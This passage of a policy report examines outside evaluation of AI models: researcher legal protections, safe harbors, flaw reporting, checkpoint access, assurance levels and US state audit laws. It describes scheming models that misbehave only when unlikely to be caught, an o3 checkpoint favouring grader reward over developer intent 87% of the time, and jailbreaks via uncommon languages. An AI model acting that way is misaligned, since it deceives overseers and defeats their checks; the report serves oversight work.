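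Still, the agreements go well beyond the summer's pilot. Apollo alone will have six people for four months, while the pilot had two researchers for three weeks. Apollo can also tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions. Several of the assessors can study checkpoints and training records, which outsiders have rarely seen. If OpenAI treats this as a first phase, the easiest improvements would be to let any employee speak to the assessors in confidence and to assign one assessor to check the company's commitments.

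Anthropic's version is harder to judge. The company promised more than OpenAI has delivered, including ongoing access, but when it announced Accenture's involvement, it said that many details were still being worked out.

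## Can researchers test a model without permission, and where do they report flaws?

Evaluators who work inside AI companies have contracts that set out what they can do. Most outside researchers have only the terms of service that every customer accepts. They can test a public model without asking, and many do, but the company may close their accounts, and in the United States they face some risk of a lawsuit. If they find a flaw, they may not know where to report it.

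This kind of testing has been useful. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists dozens of faults that outsiders found in released models. For example, researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards by writing in less common languages.

### Terms of service and account bans

A company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models, and the terms of service make that list binding. The list usually includes getting around safeguards and producing abusive or dangerous content, and many safety tests involve doing these things. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven companies and found an appeals process for suspended accounts at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

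They also knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect those involved, so the best-documented case is that of Reid Southen, an artist who investigated whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarizes existing work. Midjourney banned Southen twice after the first results were reported. It also changed its terms to threaten legal action or a permanent ban against anyone who used the service to try to violate intellectual property rights. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

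Longpre and colleagues, including Southen, say that such losses quickly reach hundreds of dollars and that blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open new accounts. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) questioned this, pointing out that they gave no evidence for the cost and that Southen had completed the work anyway.

Bans can also affect which models researchers study. The Copyright Office describes a study, MasterKey, that tested ways around several chatbots' safeguards. Its researchers left Baidu's Ernie out of their main experiment, partly because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. According to Longpre and colleagues, much uninvited research uses Meta's Llama models, which researchers can download and run without an account. Some researchers also pick milder attacks than they want to, or share their findings only with friends. These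 reports come from informal conversations with people who did the research anyway, so nobody knows how many others gave up.

### Computer-crime law

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It covers people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have, and it allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. It isn't clear how the law applies to someone who has a valid account and uses prompts to bypass a model's safeguards.

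In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not bring charges over good-faith security research. But a company can still sue. The policy also defines such research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", so someone who measures whether a model gives worse career advice to women may not qualify. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026), Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting software flaws, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

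So far, the evidence of bans is much stronger than that of lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues cite OpenAI's claim in court that The New York Times had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright case. But the Times was already suing OpenAI, so the claim is weak evidence of how the company would treat an academic.

Some tests are legally risky even if the company approves of them. In some countries, it can be a crime to knowingly get a model to produce certain images, even for research. A company's promise not to sue doesn't prevent a prosecutor from bringing charges.

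### The 2024 copyright petition

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. On the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years, and there is already one for security research.

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a Section 1201 exemption for research on bias in generative AI, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) reported. A group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which represents security companies and researchers, asked the Copyright Office to widen the exemption to "trustworthiness" research, including work on discrimination and toxic output. The Justice Department and NTIA, the federal agency that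 the Office must consult, wrote in support of protecting AI research. Opponents, including the bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, argued that the request was far too broad and that the real obstacle was AI companies' terms of use.

The Librarian denied the petition in October 2024. The Register had found that the research was probably fair use, but that section 1201 was not what stood in its way. The U.S. Copyright Office considered three kinds of barrier:

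- **Accounts.** A login does control access, and breaking into one could violate section 1201. But researchers who open a new account after a ban are using valid credentials, and most district courts have held that this is not circumvention.
- **Rate limits**, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. These require users to hold back, not to supply a password or key, so they don't control access in the sense the law means. A researcher who programs longer pauses between requests is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it.
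- **Safeguards in and around the model.** Almost endless numbers of prompts get through them in normal use. The system handles a jailbreak prompt, which is worded to get past the safeguards, in the same way as any other prompt.

The Register also found no concrete example of anyone dropping research for fear of section 1201. The petitioners' supporters had cited Longpre and colleagues' statement that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions, which was an argument against their own position.

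The denial therefore clarified the law in researchers' favor. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that researchers can now cite the ruling if a company threatens them under section 1201 for using these techniques. The ruling doesn't help them against a claim under the CFAA, or if they break encryption for a purpose other than security. An official told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a judgment on the research itself (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

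For the next round of exemptions, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets a December 7, 2026, deadline for the first comments on ten groups of proposals. It is unclear from the overview whether any of them covers AI research. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for medical device repair, so the security research exemption should continue until 2030.

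### The safe harbor proposal

A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects researchers who follow set rules. Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to promise not to sue these researchers and not to suspend their accounts. Both promises would cover research on any behavior that the company's usage policy forbids, so they would protect work on bias and harmful output as well as security.

Under the **legal safe harbor**, the company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its published rules. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, not bring claims under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith. The company also couldn't be the only judge of good faith. Meta's and Anthropic's policies reserved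 that decision for the company when Longpre and colleagues reviewed them, which left researchers with little they could rely on.

The **technical safe harbor** is a company's promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts. To distinguish researchers from criminals, the company could let people register a study in advance by giving their institution, topic, timeline and account details. If its monitoring later flagged the account, staff would check whether the activity matched the registration. A researcher who lost the account anyway could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

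Another option is to let universities or nonprofits decide who gets access. Each institution would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Meta has used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary.

In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the company's rules include
- avoid harming users, disrupting services or destroying data
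- stop if they come across other people's private data, report it and delete their copies
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days

### Would it shelter misuse?

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain the safe harbor's protection by claiming to be researchers, because protection would depend on what people did. Someone who used a model to write malware and attacked a hospital with it would have broken the rules and the law, so the safe harbor would not apply.

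That answer is convincing for the legal half. Criminals who plan to attack a hospital already face prison, so a company's promise not to sue honest researchers is unlikely to affect their decision.

It is less convincing for the technical half. By the time a company works out that an account holder lied, that person may already have instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. Bans also slow attackers down, and a false registration might delay a ban. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off needs more study. They wrote in early 2024, when models were much less capable.

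Under the proposed wording, a company would promise not to penalize a researcher's account, but it could leave its filters on. A registered researcher could keep testing the filters with questions about pathogens but would get no more help than other customers. Anyone who needed a helpful-only model would still have to apply for it separately.

Registration could also make misuse easier to spot. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts in a month and 40 of them belong to registered researchers. Staff can check those 40 against their registration forms and treat the other 9,960 as they do now. But stricter checks exclude more honest people. Longpre and colleagues propose that the company check whether an account belongs to a recognized research institution, a test that an independent artist such as Southen might fail.

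### Who offers protection in 2026?

No US law gives general protection to people who test AI models in good faith, so researchers have to rely on government policies and company promises, most of which cover only security research.

After seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI went further than most companies and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed deliberate attacks on its models if researchers reported the harmful results immediately. Google, Inflection and Midjourney had no safe harbor at the time. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* later concluded that few companies help independent researchers test their systems.

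In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for AI research that any company using its platform can adopt. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the protection covers tests of behavior unique to AI systems, such as unintended outputs and ways around safety measures. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith research. The company can't withdraw the protection afterwards or decide by itself what counts as good faith.

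However, HackerOne's AI safe harbor is optional, while its older one for security research on traditional software is on by default in new programs. Adopting the AI safe harbor doesn't change which systems a company allows people to test. It also covers lawsuits but not account bans, so it provides only the legal half of the protection Longpre and colleagues asked for.

| Protection | What it prevents | Security | Harmful output | Bias |
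|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy (2022) | federal charges under the CFAA | yes | unclear | unclear |
| Section 1201 exemption for security research | copyright claims over circumvention | yes | only if it is a security matter | no |
| OpenAI's safe harbor, as extended in 2024 | legal action by OpenAI | yes | at least some academic research | not named |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor (2026) | legal action by companies that adopt it | only flaws in how the AI behaves | yes | not named, but could count as an unintended output |

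Companies also run programs that researchers can apply to join. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI chooses the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work, sometimes for as little as five to ten hours a year. A separate program takes applications for research on safety and misuse. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, allows researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove a vulnerability. The policy bars them from telling anyone else about it without notice from Anthropic, though the company says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing.

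### Reporting a flaw

Researchers who are protected from lawsuits still need to know where to report a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 specialists in AI, security, law and policy, proposes a reporting system. Longpre and Appel summarize the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They say many researchers currently report nothing, or tell only one developer about a flaw that also affects others.

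The system starts with a **standard report form**. The researcher names the AI system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. The form also includes the policy the behavior violates and tags that help the company decide how urgent the problem is. For a bad output, the researcher should say how often it occurs on relevant prompts, because almost any model will produce something bad if prompted enough times.

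Each company would publish **rules of engagement** for testers and promise not to take legal action unless there was evidence that someone had broken them, which puts the burden of proof on the company. Each company would also set up a reporting page where people could report flaws anonymously and still answer its questions while it worked on the problem. Many companies offer only an email address, which makes it difficult to stay anonymous and still answer questions.

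**Flaw bounties** are payments for useful reports of flaws. Software companies have long paid for reports of security bugs, and some AI developers do too, but the AI developers' bounties often exclude other flaws. Longpre and Appel want them to cover safety and trustworthiness flaws as well.

The last part is a **Disclosure Coordination Center**, which would pass each report to everyone who needed it. That might include the developer, companies that build apps on the model, websites that host copies of it, and government agencies. The center would also decide how long to keep a sensitive flaw confidential and consider requests to extend that period.

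### How does this compare with software?

The plan draws heavily on how security researchers report software bugs. They usually tell the company privately, give it time to fix the problem and then publish. Many companies promise not to sue them. GitHub, for example, says it won't take civil or criminal action over accidental or good-faith violations of its bug bounty policy. The early steps of this process work fairly well for AI flaws, but the later steps work less well.

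| Step | Software vulnerability | AI flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize it | the program lets someone do what they shouldn't be able to do | people may disagree about whether the output is wrong |
| Reproduce it | the same steps usually give the same result | the model may fail on only some attempts, and the company may change it without notice |
| Report it | to the maker of the program | to the model's developer, the app's maker or both |
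| Fix it | change the faulty code | retrain the model or add a filter, which may only make the failure rarer |
| Warn others | find products that use the same code | test other models, because unrelated ones may have the same flaw |
| Publish | after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days | similar, but some flaws have no complete fix |

The comparison is weakest on secrecy. Companies keep a software vulnerability quiet because attackers could use it before there is a fix. The same reasoning applies to a jailbreak that makes a model explain how to build a weapon. But a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or rejects job applicants because of their names harms people without any attacker, so keeping the flaw quiet for 90 days protects the company more than its users.

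Deadlines are also harder to set. Major models come out about 110 days apart, so a 90-day wait could last for most of the time a model is the company's newest. A shorter wait may not leave enough time to retrain and retest the model, especially if several developers have to do so.

Finally, it's harder to find out who is affected. If a bug is in shared code, each company can check whether its products contain that code. But two AI models can have the same flaw without sharing any code, perhaps because their developers used similar training data or methods. The only way to know is to test each model, and a researcher may not have permission to test them all, which is the best argument for a coordination center.

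### One flaw from discovery to publication

This invented case assumes that the proposed system exists. A pharmacist at a university notices that a chatbot recommends too much of a painkiller for a child when a parent writes in Spanish and gives the child's weight in pounds. The model seems to treat the pounds as kilograms, which makes the dose 2.2 times what it should be.

The pharmacist registers a study with the developer and then asks 400 questions in Spanish and 400 in English. The model gives a dangerous dose in 28 of the Spanish answers (7%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points) and 2 of the English ones. The developer's monitoring flags the account for asking hundreds of questions about drug doses, but a reviewer finds the registration and leaves the account open. Two other developers' rules also allow such tests, so the pharmacist tries their models and finds the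 same problem in only one of them.

On day 1, the pharmacist sends the coordination center the form with the model versions, prompts and failure rates. The center forwards it to the two affected developers and to a company whose parenting app uses one of the models. The center plans to publish the details after 90 days. Because children are at risk in the meantime, it immediately warns parents not to rely on chatbots for medicine doses. Early warnings about most software bugs might help attackers, but this one gives them nothing useful.

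By day 40, the first developer has reproduced the error and retrained its model. The pharmacist asks it 400 new questions in Spanish and gets no dangerous doses. This is good evidence that the rate is now below about 0.75%, though it may not be zero. The second developer asks for another 30 days to include the fix in its next model, and the center agrees.

The center publishes the full report on day 120, including the prompts so that other developers can check their own models. The report also states that the parenting app still uses the old version of the first model, which never received the fix. The developer pays the pharmacist a bounty.

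In reality, the pharmacist would have had a harder time in 2026. A safe harbor limited to security research would not have covered a study of medical advice, and the developer might have closed the pharmacist's account before the study ended. The pharmacist would also have had to find the right contact at each company.

### What has been built since?

The clearest progress is on legal protection. HackerOne lists *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* among the recommendations its AI safe harbor follows, and companies can adopt the safe harbor's wording. They can also buy a reporting page from HackerOne, Bugcrowd or Humane Intelligence. People from HackerOne and Bugcrowd helped write the paper, and both companies have a commercial interest in the paper's plan.

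The report form builds on work by the AI Incident Database, the AI Vulnerability Database and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. People from Google and Microsoft contributed to the paper, but that doesn't commit either company to accepting the form.

The coordination center still seems to be only a proposal. It would need money, staff who could judge very different kinds of flaws, and the trust of competing developers. Until something like it exists, a researcher who finds a flaw in several models has to report it to each developer separately.

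## How can development be organized so that outsiders can evaluate the model?

Much of what evaluators need has to exist before they arrive. For example, they can't test earlier checkpoints or check thresholds unless the developer saved the checkpoints and wrote down the thresholds. A developer that wants a credible outside evaluation has to start preparing before it trains the model and continue after release.

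### Before training: thresholds and secret tests

A developer should begin by writing down what it expects to be true of the model, which test will check this, what score would disprove it and what the company would then do. Doing this before seeing any results prevents it from quietly changing the criteria later. Google sets thresholds called critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. In a report to the OECD, Google describes early-warning tests that leave a safety buffer below each threshold, and says it may also use outside evaluators to help judge how close a model is.

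The size of the buffer depends on how often the company tests. Suppose the threshold is a score of 20% on a set of laboratory questions, and scores are rising by 5 points a month. If the company tests every two months, scores could rise 10 points between tests, so its alarm should go off at 10%.

Test questions have to stay out of the training data. Evaluators can mark their files with a canary, a string of characters that appears nowhere else. Developers can then remove any document that contains the string. A model that can complete the string was probably trained on the test. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on evaluators' questions without consent.

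A public program can hold the test questions. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers have not seen. Anyone who accepts the rules can apply to take part. Data providers contribute a private dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers learn how their models compare with others on the same data.

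NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests of how well models interpret images: 641 trials on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on variants in the human genome, and 3,000 on recognizing public safety emergencies. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, but it started with results from one example model. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the agency warned that early scores may not predict performance elsewhere and are not a government endorsement. None of the first tests covers dangerous abilities, so for now AITE is more useful as an example of how to protect test data than as a safety check.

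An evaluator's questions are harder to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's computers, because the evaluator has to send them there. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an attempt to solve this problem, in which Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

The evaluator and the model's owner first approved the code that would run. The encrypted questions and weights then went into a secure enclave, and the hardware produced a signed report of what was running. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI ran the first evaluation, using unreleased questions from the benchmark organization MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own questions. An earlier trial in 2024 used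 only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

The arrangement still requires some trust in Google. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code and that Google's own services verified the report on what was running. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, fit on one GPU, while the largest models need many. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. The partners published the method but no safety score.

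### During training: checkpoints and a record of decisions

Most outside tests examine the finished model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that these tests could miss scheming, which may be easier to see in a checkpoint from partway through training. Evaluators can catch a scheming model if it misbehaves carelessly or if they can understand its reasoning. By the end of training, a model might have learned to misbehave only when it is unlikely to be caught, and its reasoning might have become too hard to interpret.

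Apollo is unsure how likely this is. MINT Research describes an experiment in which Apollo studied checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with what the grader would reward over what the developer wanted 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier checkpoint. A model's behavior can therefore change a lot during training. However, the problem was more visible in the later checkpoint, so the experiment doesn't show that bad behavior becomes hidden before training ends.

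Saving checkpoints is cheap compared with training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so 50 checkpoints need about 100 terabytes. The developer can run the evaluators' tests on these checkpoints itself or, better, let evaluators query them and follow up on what they find.

The developer should also record each time it changed the training and why. For example, its staff might notice alarming statements in the model's reasoning and add training examples of more acceptable reasoning. One such correction may be sensible, but after many rounds the model may have learned to write reasoning that looks good to its developers, which would make a clean reasoning trace weaker evidence of good intentions. An evaluator who sees only the final model can't tell how many rounds there were.

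According to MINT Research, Anthropic internally checks training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practices) before using them, then monitors the training data and the model's attempts. Anthropic said it had not measured how well these checks work and had found some faulty environments only after training on them. This is a good reason to let outsiders see the records. OpenAI has agreed to let METR and Apollo see them for parts of its training.

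Training data is valuable, so companies will want to limit how much outsiders see. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two checkpoints that behave differently. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and OpenMined have demonstrated that evaluators can query a private training dataset without access to the sensitive data. Apollo also points out that evaluators can work while training continues, which avoids delaying the release. Apollo plans to offer these assessments itself, so it has an interest in their becoming standard.

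### Before release: a frozen version

Evaluators need a version that stays the same while they test it. The developer has to freeze the model together with its system prompt, tools and filters. If it must fix something during the test period, it should tell the evaluators exactly what changed so that they can repeat the affected tests.

Evaluating a frozen version of a model is of little use if the company releases a different one. Brundage and colleagues note that developers have many versions of a model at once, including previews for partners and versions for particular customers. Testing the best-protected version reveals little about the others. At higher levels of assurance, auditors would compare statistical signatures of the tested and released models to check that they match.

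Alongside the frozen version, the developer should prepare a helpful-only variant with the same underlying abilities, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. OpenAI also gives evaluators instructions for getting the best performance from its models. It asks those measuring capabilities to run at least one baseline test with Codex, its coding agent, because users are likely to work with the model that way. Such guidance should prevent some scores from being too low. Evaluators should still try their own methods, since the company may not know the best one or may have a reason not to share it.

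The release schedule also has to leave enough time for outside testing. If the launch date is fixed and training runs late, testing is the easiest step to shorten. A company can avoid this by promising to launch no sooner than a set period, such as 20 business days, after evaluators receive the frozen version.

### After release: when a finding expires

Released models change often, sometimes under the same product name, so each version needs an identifier that appears in the product, the logs and the evaluation report. AITE's published results will list the model, dataset, task, metric and uncertainty.

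After an incident, evaluators can use logs to reconstruct what happened, but the investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to work from incomplete transcripts. A company should decide in advance what to record, how long to keep it and who can read it, particularly because logs can contain customers' private data.

Practices for notifying outside evaluators of changes to a system are less developed. Brundage and colleagues found in late 2025 that companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risk. They propose that every finding list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically if one of them changes significantly. Auditors would review slow-moving matters, such as safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor settings that can change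 at any time.

Suppose evaluators give version 3.0 of a model 200 laboratory questions and it gets 12% right, below the danger threshold of 20%. Six weeks later, the developer releases version 3.1, trained on more scientific papers to make it more useful to biologists. The earlier result no longer shows that the current model is below the threshold, because the update could have improved the ability the evaluators measured.

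Before repeating the whole evaluation, they could give version 3.1 a random set of 50 new questions of the same kind and treat 10 or more correct answers as an alarm. If the model's true success rate had risen to 30%, this check would miss the change about 4% of the time. If the rate were still 12%, the check would raise a false alarm about 7% of the time. A score below 10 would make a large jump unlikely but would not rule out a smaller rise past 20%.

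The update would not void every finding. For example, if auditors had confirmed that the company's board receives reports of serious incidents, that would probably still be true. Findings can also expire when the developer changes nothing, because someone outside the company may discover a better harness or a new way around the safeguards. An expiry date is therefore useful even for a model that never changes.

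The hard part is deciding which changes to a model should require a new evaluation. In aviation, an organization has to apply for an amended certificate when changes mean it no longer meets the requirements for its current one. AI companies change their products much more often, and there is no agreement yet on how large a change in ability should require re-evaluation.

### Lessons from secure software

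Software engineers use the term security by design for building protection into a product from the start instead of adding it after an attack. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Jonathan Spring of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, presented seven goals:

- use multi-factor authentication more widely
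- reduce default passwords
- eliminate whole classes of vulnerability
- get more customers to install security patches
- publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities
- be open about the vulnerabilities that people report
- help customers gather evidence of intrusions

The last three goals make a product easier for outsiders to check. For AI companies, the equivalents are rules for disclosing flaws, public records of known flaws, and logs. Eliminating a class of vulnerability also saves evaluators work. If an AI agent has no permission to delete customers' files, evaluators don't have to test thousands of prompts that might cause it to do so.

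Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security incidents at Carnegie Mellon University, told the workshop that secure development practices would have removed "about half" of the vulnerabilities McIlvenny had seen in AI systems. This is one expert's estimate from 2024, and it probably reflects the kinds of problems that people report to a security team. It is still plausible, because much of an AI product is ordinary software. Irregular's accidental internet access, for example, came from a configuration error. But good software practices would not stop a model from lying or giving bad medical advice, so evaluators would still need to test for such problems.

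### The four AI Assurance Levels

The more a developer prepares and shares, the stronger the conclusions an auditor can reach. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. The level describes the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The costs below are their rough guesses.

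| Level | Main evidence | Example of a conclusion | What could still be wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | a few weeks or months with several versions of one system, some internal documents and the company's own statements | three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | abilities that need better elicitation, or practices that differ from the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
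| AAL-2, moderate | months of work with deeper model access, logs, internal records and interviews | the auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | problems in areas they did not sample, or hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | years of monitoring, with access to all models, relevant staff and records | the company did no undisclosed training above an agreed size | sabotaged monitoring tools, or several parties working together to deceive | several million dollars a year |
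| AAL-4, very high | constant checks of hardware and software, surprise inspections and several independent teams | the company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | completely new methods of evasion, or unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, which can reveal carelessness but may not reveal deliberate fraud. An AAL-3 audit should catch most attempts at concealment. AAL-4 is meant to convince someone who assumes the company will cheat if it can, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty.

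In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 "the peak of current practices". At the time, most evaluators had only public access, and few could see reasoning traces or internal documents. They considered METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report one of the first AAL-1 audits. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

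Some work has since gone further. Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI includes checkpoints, training data and interviews, which are typical of AAL-2. But it focuses on whether models could work against OpenAI, while AAL-2 also calls for a broader look at the company's practices.

### What AAL-3 and AAL-4 still need

At the two highest levels, auditors have to know that the company isn't hiding anything important. One method is compute accounting, which tracks what a company's chips were doing. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours. If reliable records account for 97% of that time, about 2.2 million chip-hours are unexplained. Auditors can then rule out a secret training run on these chips that needed more than that, although they can't tell what the unexplained hours were used for. They would also have to make sure that the company had no other chips.

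This works only if the records are genuine. Researchers are developing proof-of-training methods, which would confirm that a company trained a model the way it claims. They are also developing zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. A company could use one to show that the model it is running is the one auditors examined, while keeping the weights secret. These proofs currently take too much computing power to use on large models.

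Auditors also need to notice changes without creating a new route for theft. A data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction, could send a small, agreed set of measurements out of a data center while preventing anyone from sending commands back in. Resident auditors at companies and rewards for whistleblowers who reveal hidden training runs would need no new technology.

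Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. The double-blind pilot was progress, but its limits now make early 2027 look optimistic for AAL-3.

### Will developers build to the test?

Once a score matters, companies have a reason to improve the score instead of the thing it measures. They can do this without cheating in training. MINT Research reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points. The highest score will be about 6 points too high on average, by luck. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, because the company can still choose which result to publish.

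AITE partly addresses this problem, since NIST says it will post the results of all submitted systems. Evaluators can also ask the developer to name the release version before testing starts, and then check that version on new questions. MLCommons keeps reserve questions to replace old ones. None of these measures stops a company from training on similar material, so evaluators should also change the types of task and do some open-ended red teaming.

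The objection applies most strongly to a fixed, public test with a pass mark, and much less to the other preparations described here. Saving checkpoints and logs doesn't tell a developer what evaluators will look for, and it may help evaluators find out whether the developer built to the test. Thresholds can be public as long as the test questions stay secret.

### Does the cost favor large firms?

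An AAL-1 audit costs up to an estimated $600,000. That is 0.12% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 12% for one that earns $5 million. Audits also take staff time, and large companies already have the lawyers and security teams to arrange them. The double-blind pilot suggests that this work can cost more than the extra computing.

Standard contracts and shared tools would help small companies most, because they could avoid paying to develop their own. In a comment to NIST, Apollo Research argued that clear guidance and standards can help small businesses compete on more equal terms. Apollo would benefit from greater demand for evaluations, but its argument is reasonable, because a small company can prepare more cheaply if every customer and evaluator asks for the same evidence.

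Rules can also exempt small companies. The audit requirement in a new Illinois law, for example, applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a rule would not affect most startups, so the objection has little force against it. But a revenue threshold would also exempt a small company with a very capable model, even if the model were as dangerous as a large company's. Brundage and colleagues suggest basing the audit level partly on how close a company's models are to the best available, for example within three months. The small company would then be covered, but it would need an AAL-2 audit costing $1 million or more.

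## What do United States laws and policies require?

As of early December 2026, no US law in force requires AI companies to hire an outside evaluator. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. California has passed rules for auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. At the federal level, companies have made voluntary commitments, the president has issued an executive order, and members of Congress have drafted bills that have not passed.

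### The state laws compared

| Law | Who is covered | Who can be the auditor | What the auditor can see | What becomes public | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | a firm with experience of frontier safety experts and no financial interest in the developer | all materials "reasonably necessary", unredacted | a summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
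| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | much the same developers | no auditor required | up to the company | how the company uses outside assessors | civil fines |
| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | auditors who want a state designation | experts who are independent of the company they assess | up to the contract | the criteria for designation | suspension or loss of the designation |
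| California AB 1405 (from 2029) | anyone who sells certain AI audits | registered auditors who meet independence rules | up to the contract | details of each registered auditor | removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |

### Illinois: an audit of promises

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. Most of the law follows the same template as California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

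Under that template, a large developer publishes a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it also reports how far outside evaluators were involved. California and New York require nothing more on third-party evaluation, so a company could comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. OpenAI supports the three-state model as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

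The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor each year to determine whether the company substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and reports, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test for biological abilities before every release and to add extra safeguards to any model that scores above 40%. If staff ran the test a week after the launch, the auditor has to report the late test. But using the 40% threshold would comply with the framework even if that threshold were dangerously high, because the company chose the number itself.

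The attorney general can seek a fine when a company breaks its own framework. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since a precise promise is easier to break. Two other rules limit how vague a framework can be. It has to cover ten set topics, and the company has to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

The access rule broadly covers "materials" but does not mention interviews with staff or queries to a model, so a company could contest requests for either. The company can also restrict auditors' note-taking and make them read documents on its premises.

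The auditor's report must list everyone who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest and the methods used, and the lead auditor must sign it. The company can redact trade secrets and security details before publishing, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. State officials receive the redacted version too, which makes it hard for them to judge whether a redaction was proper. The company must keep an unredacted copy, which the attorney general could presumably demand in a lawsuit.

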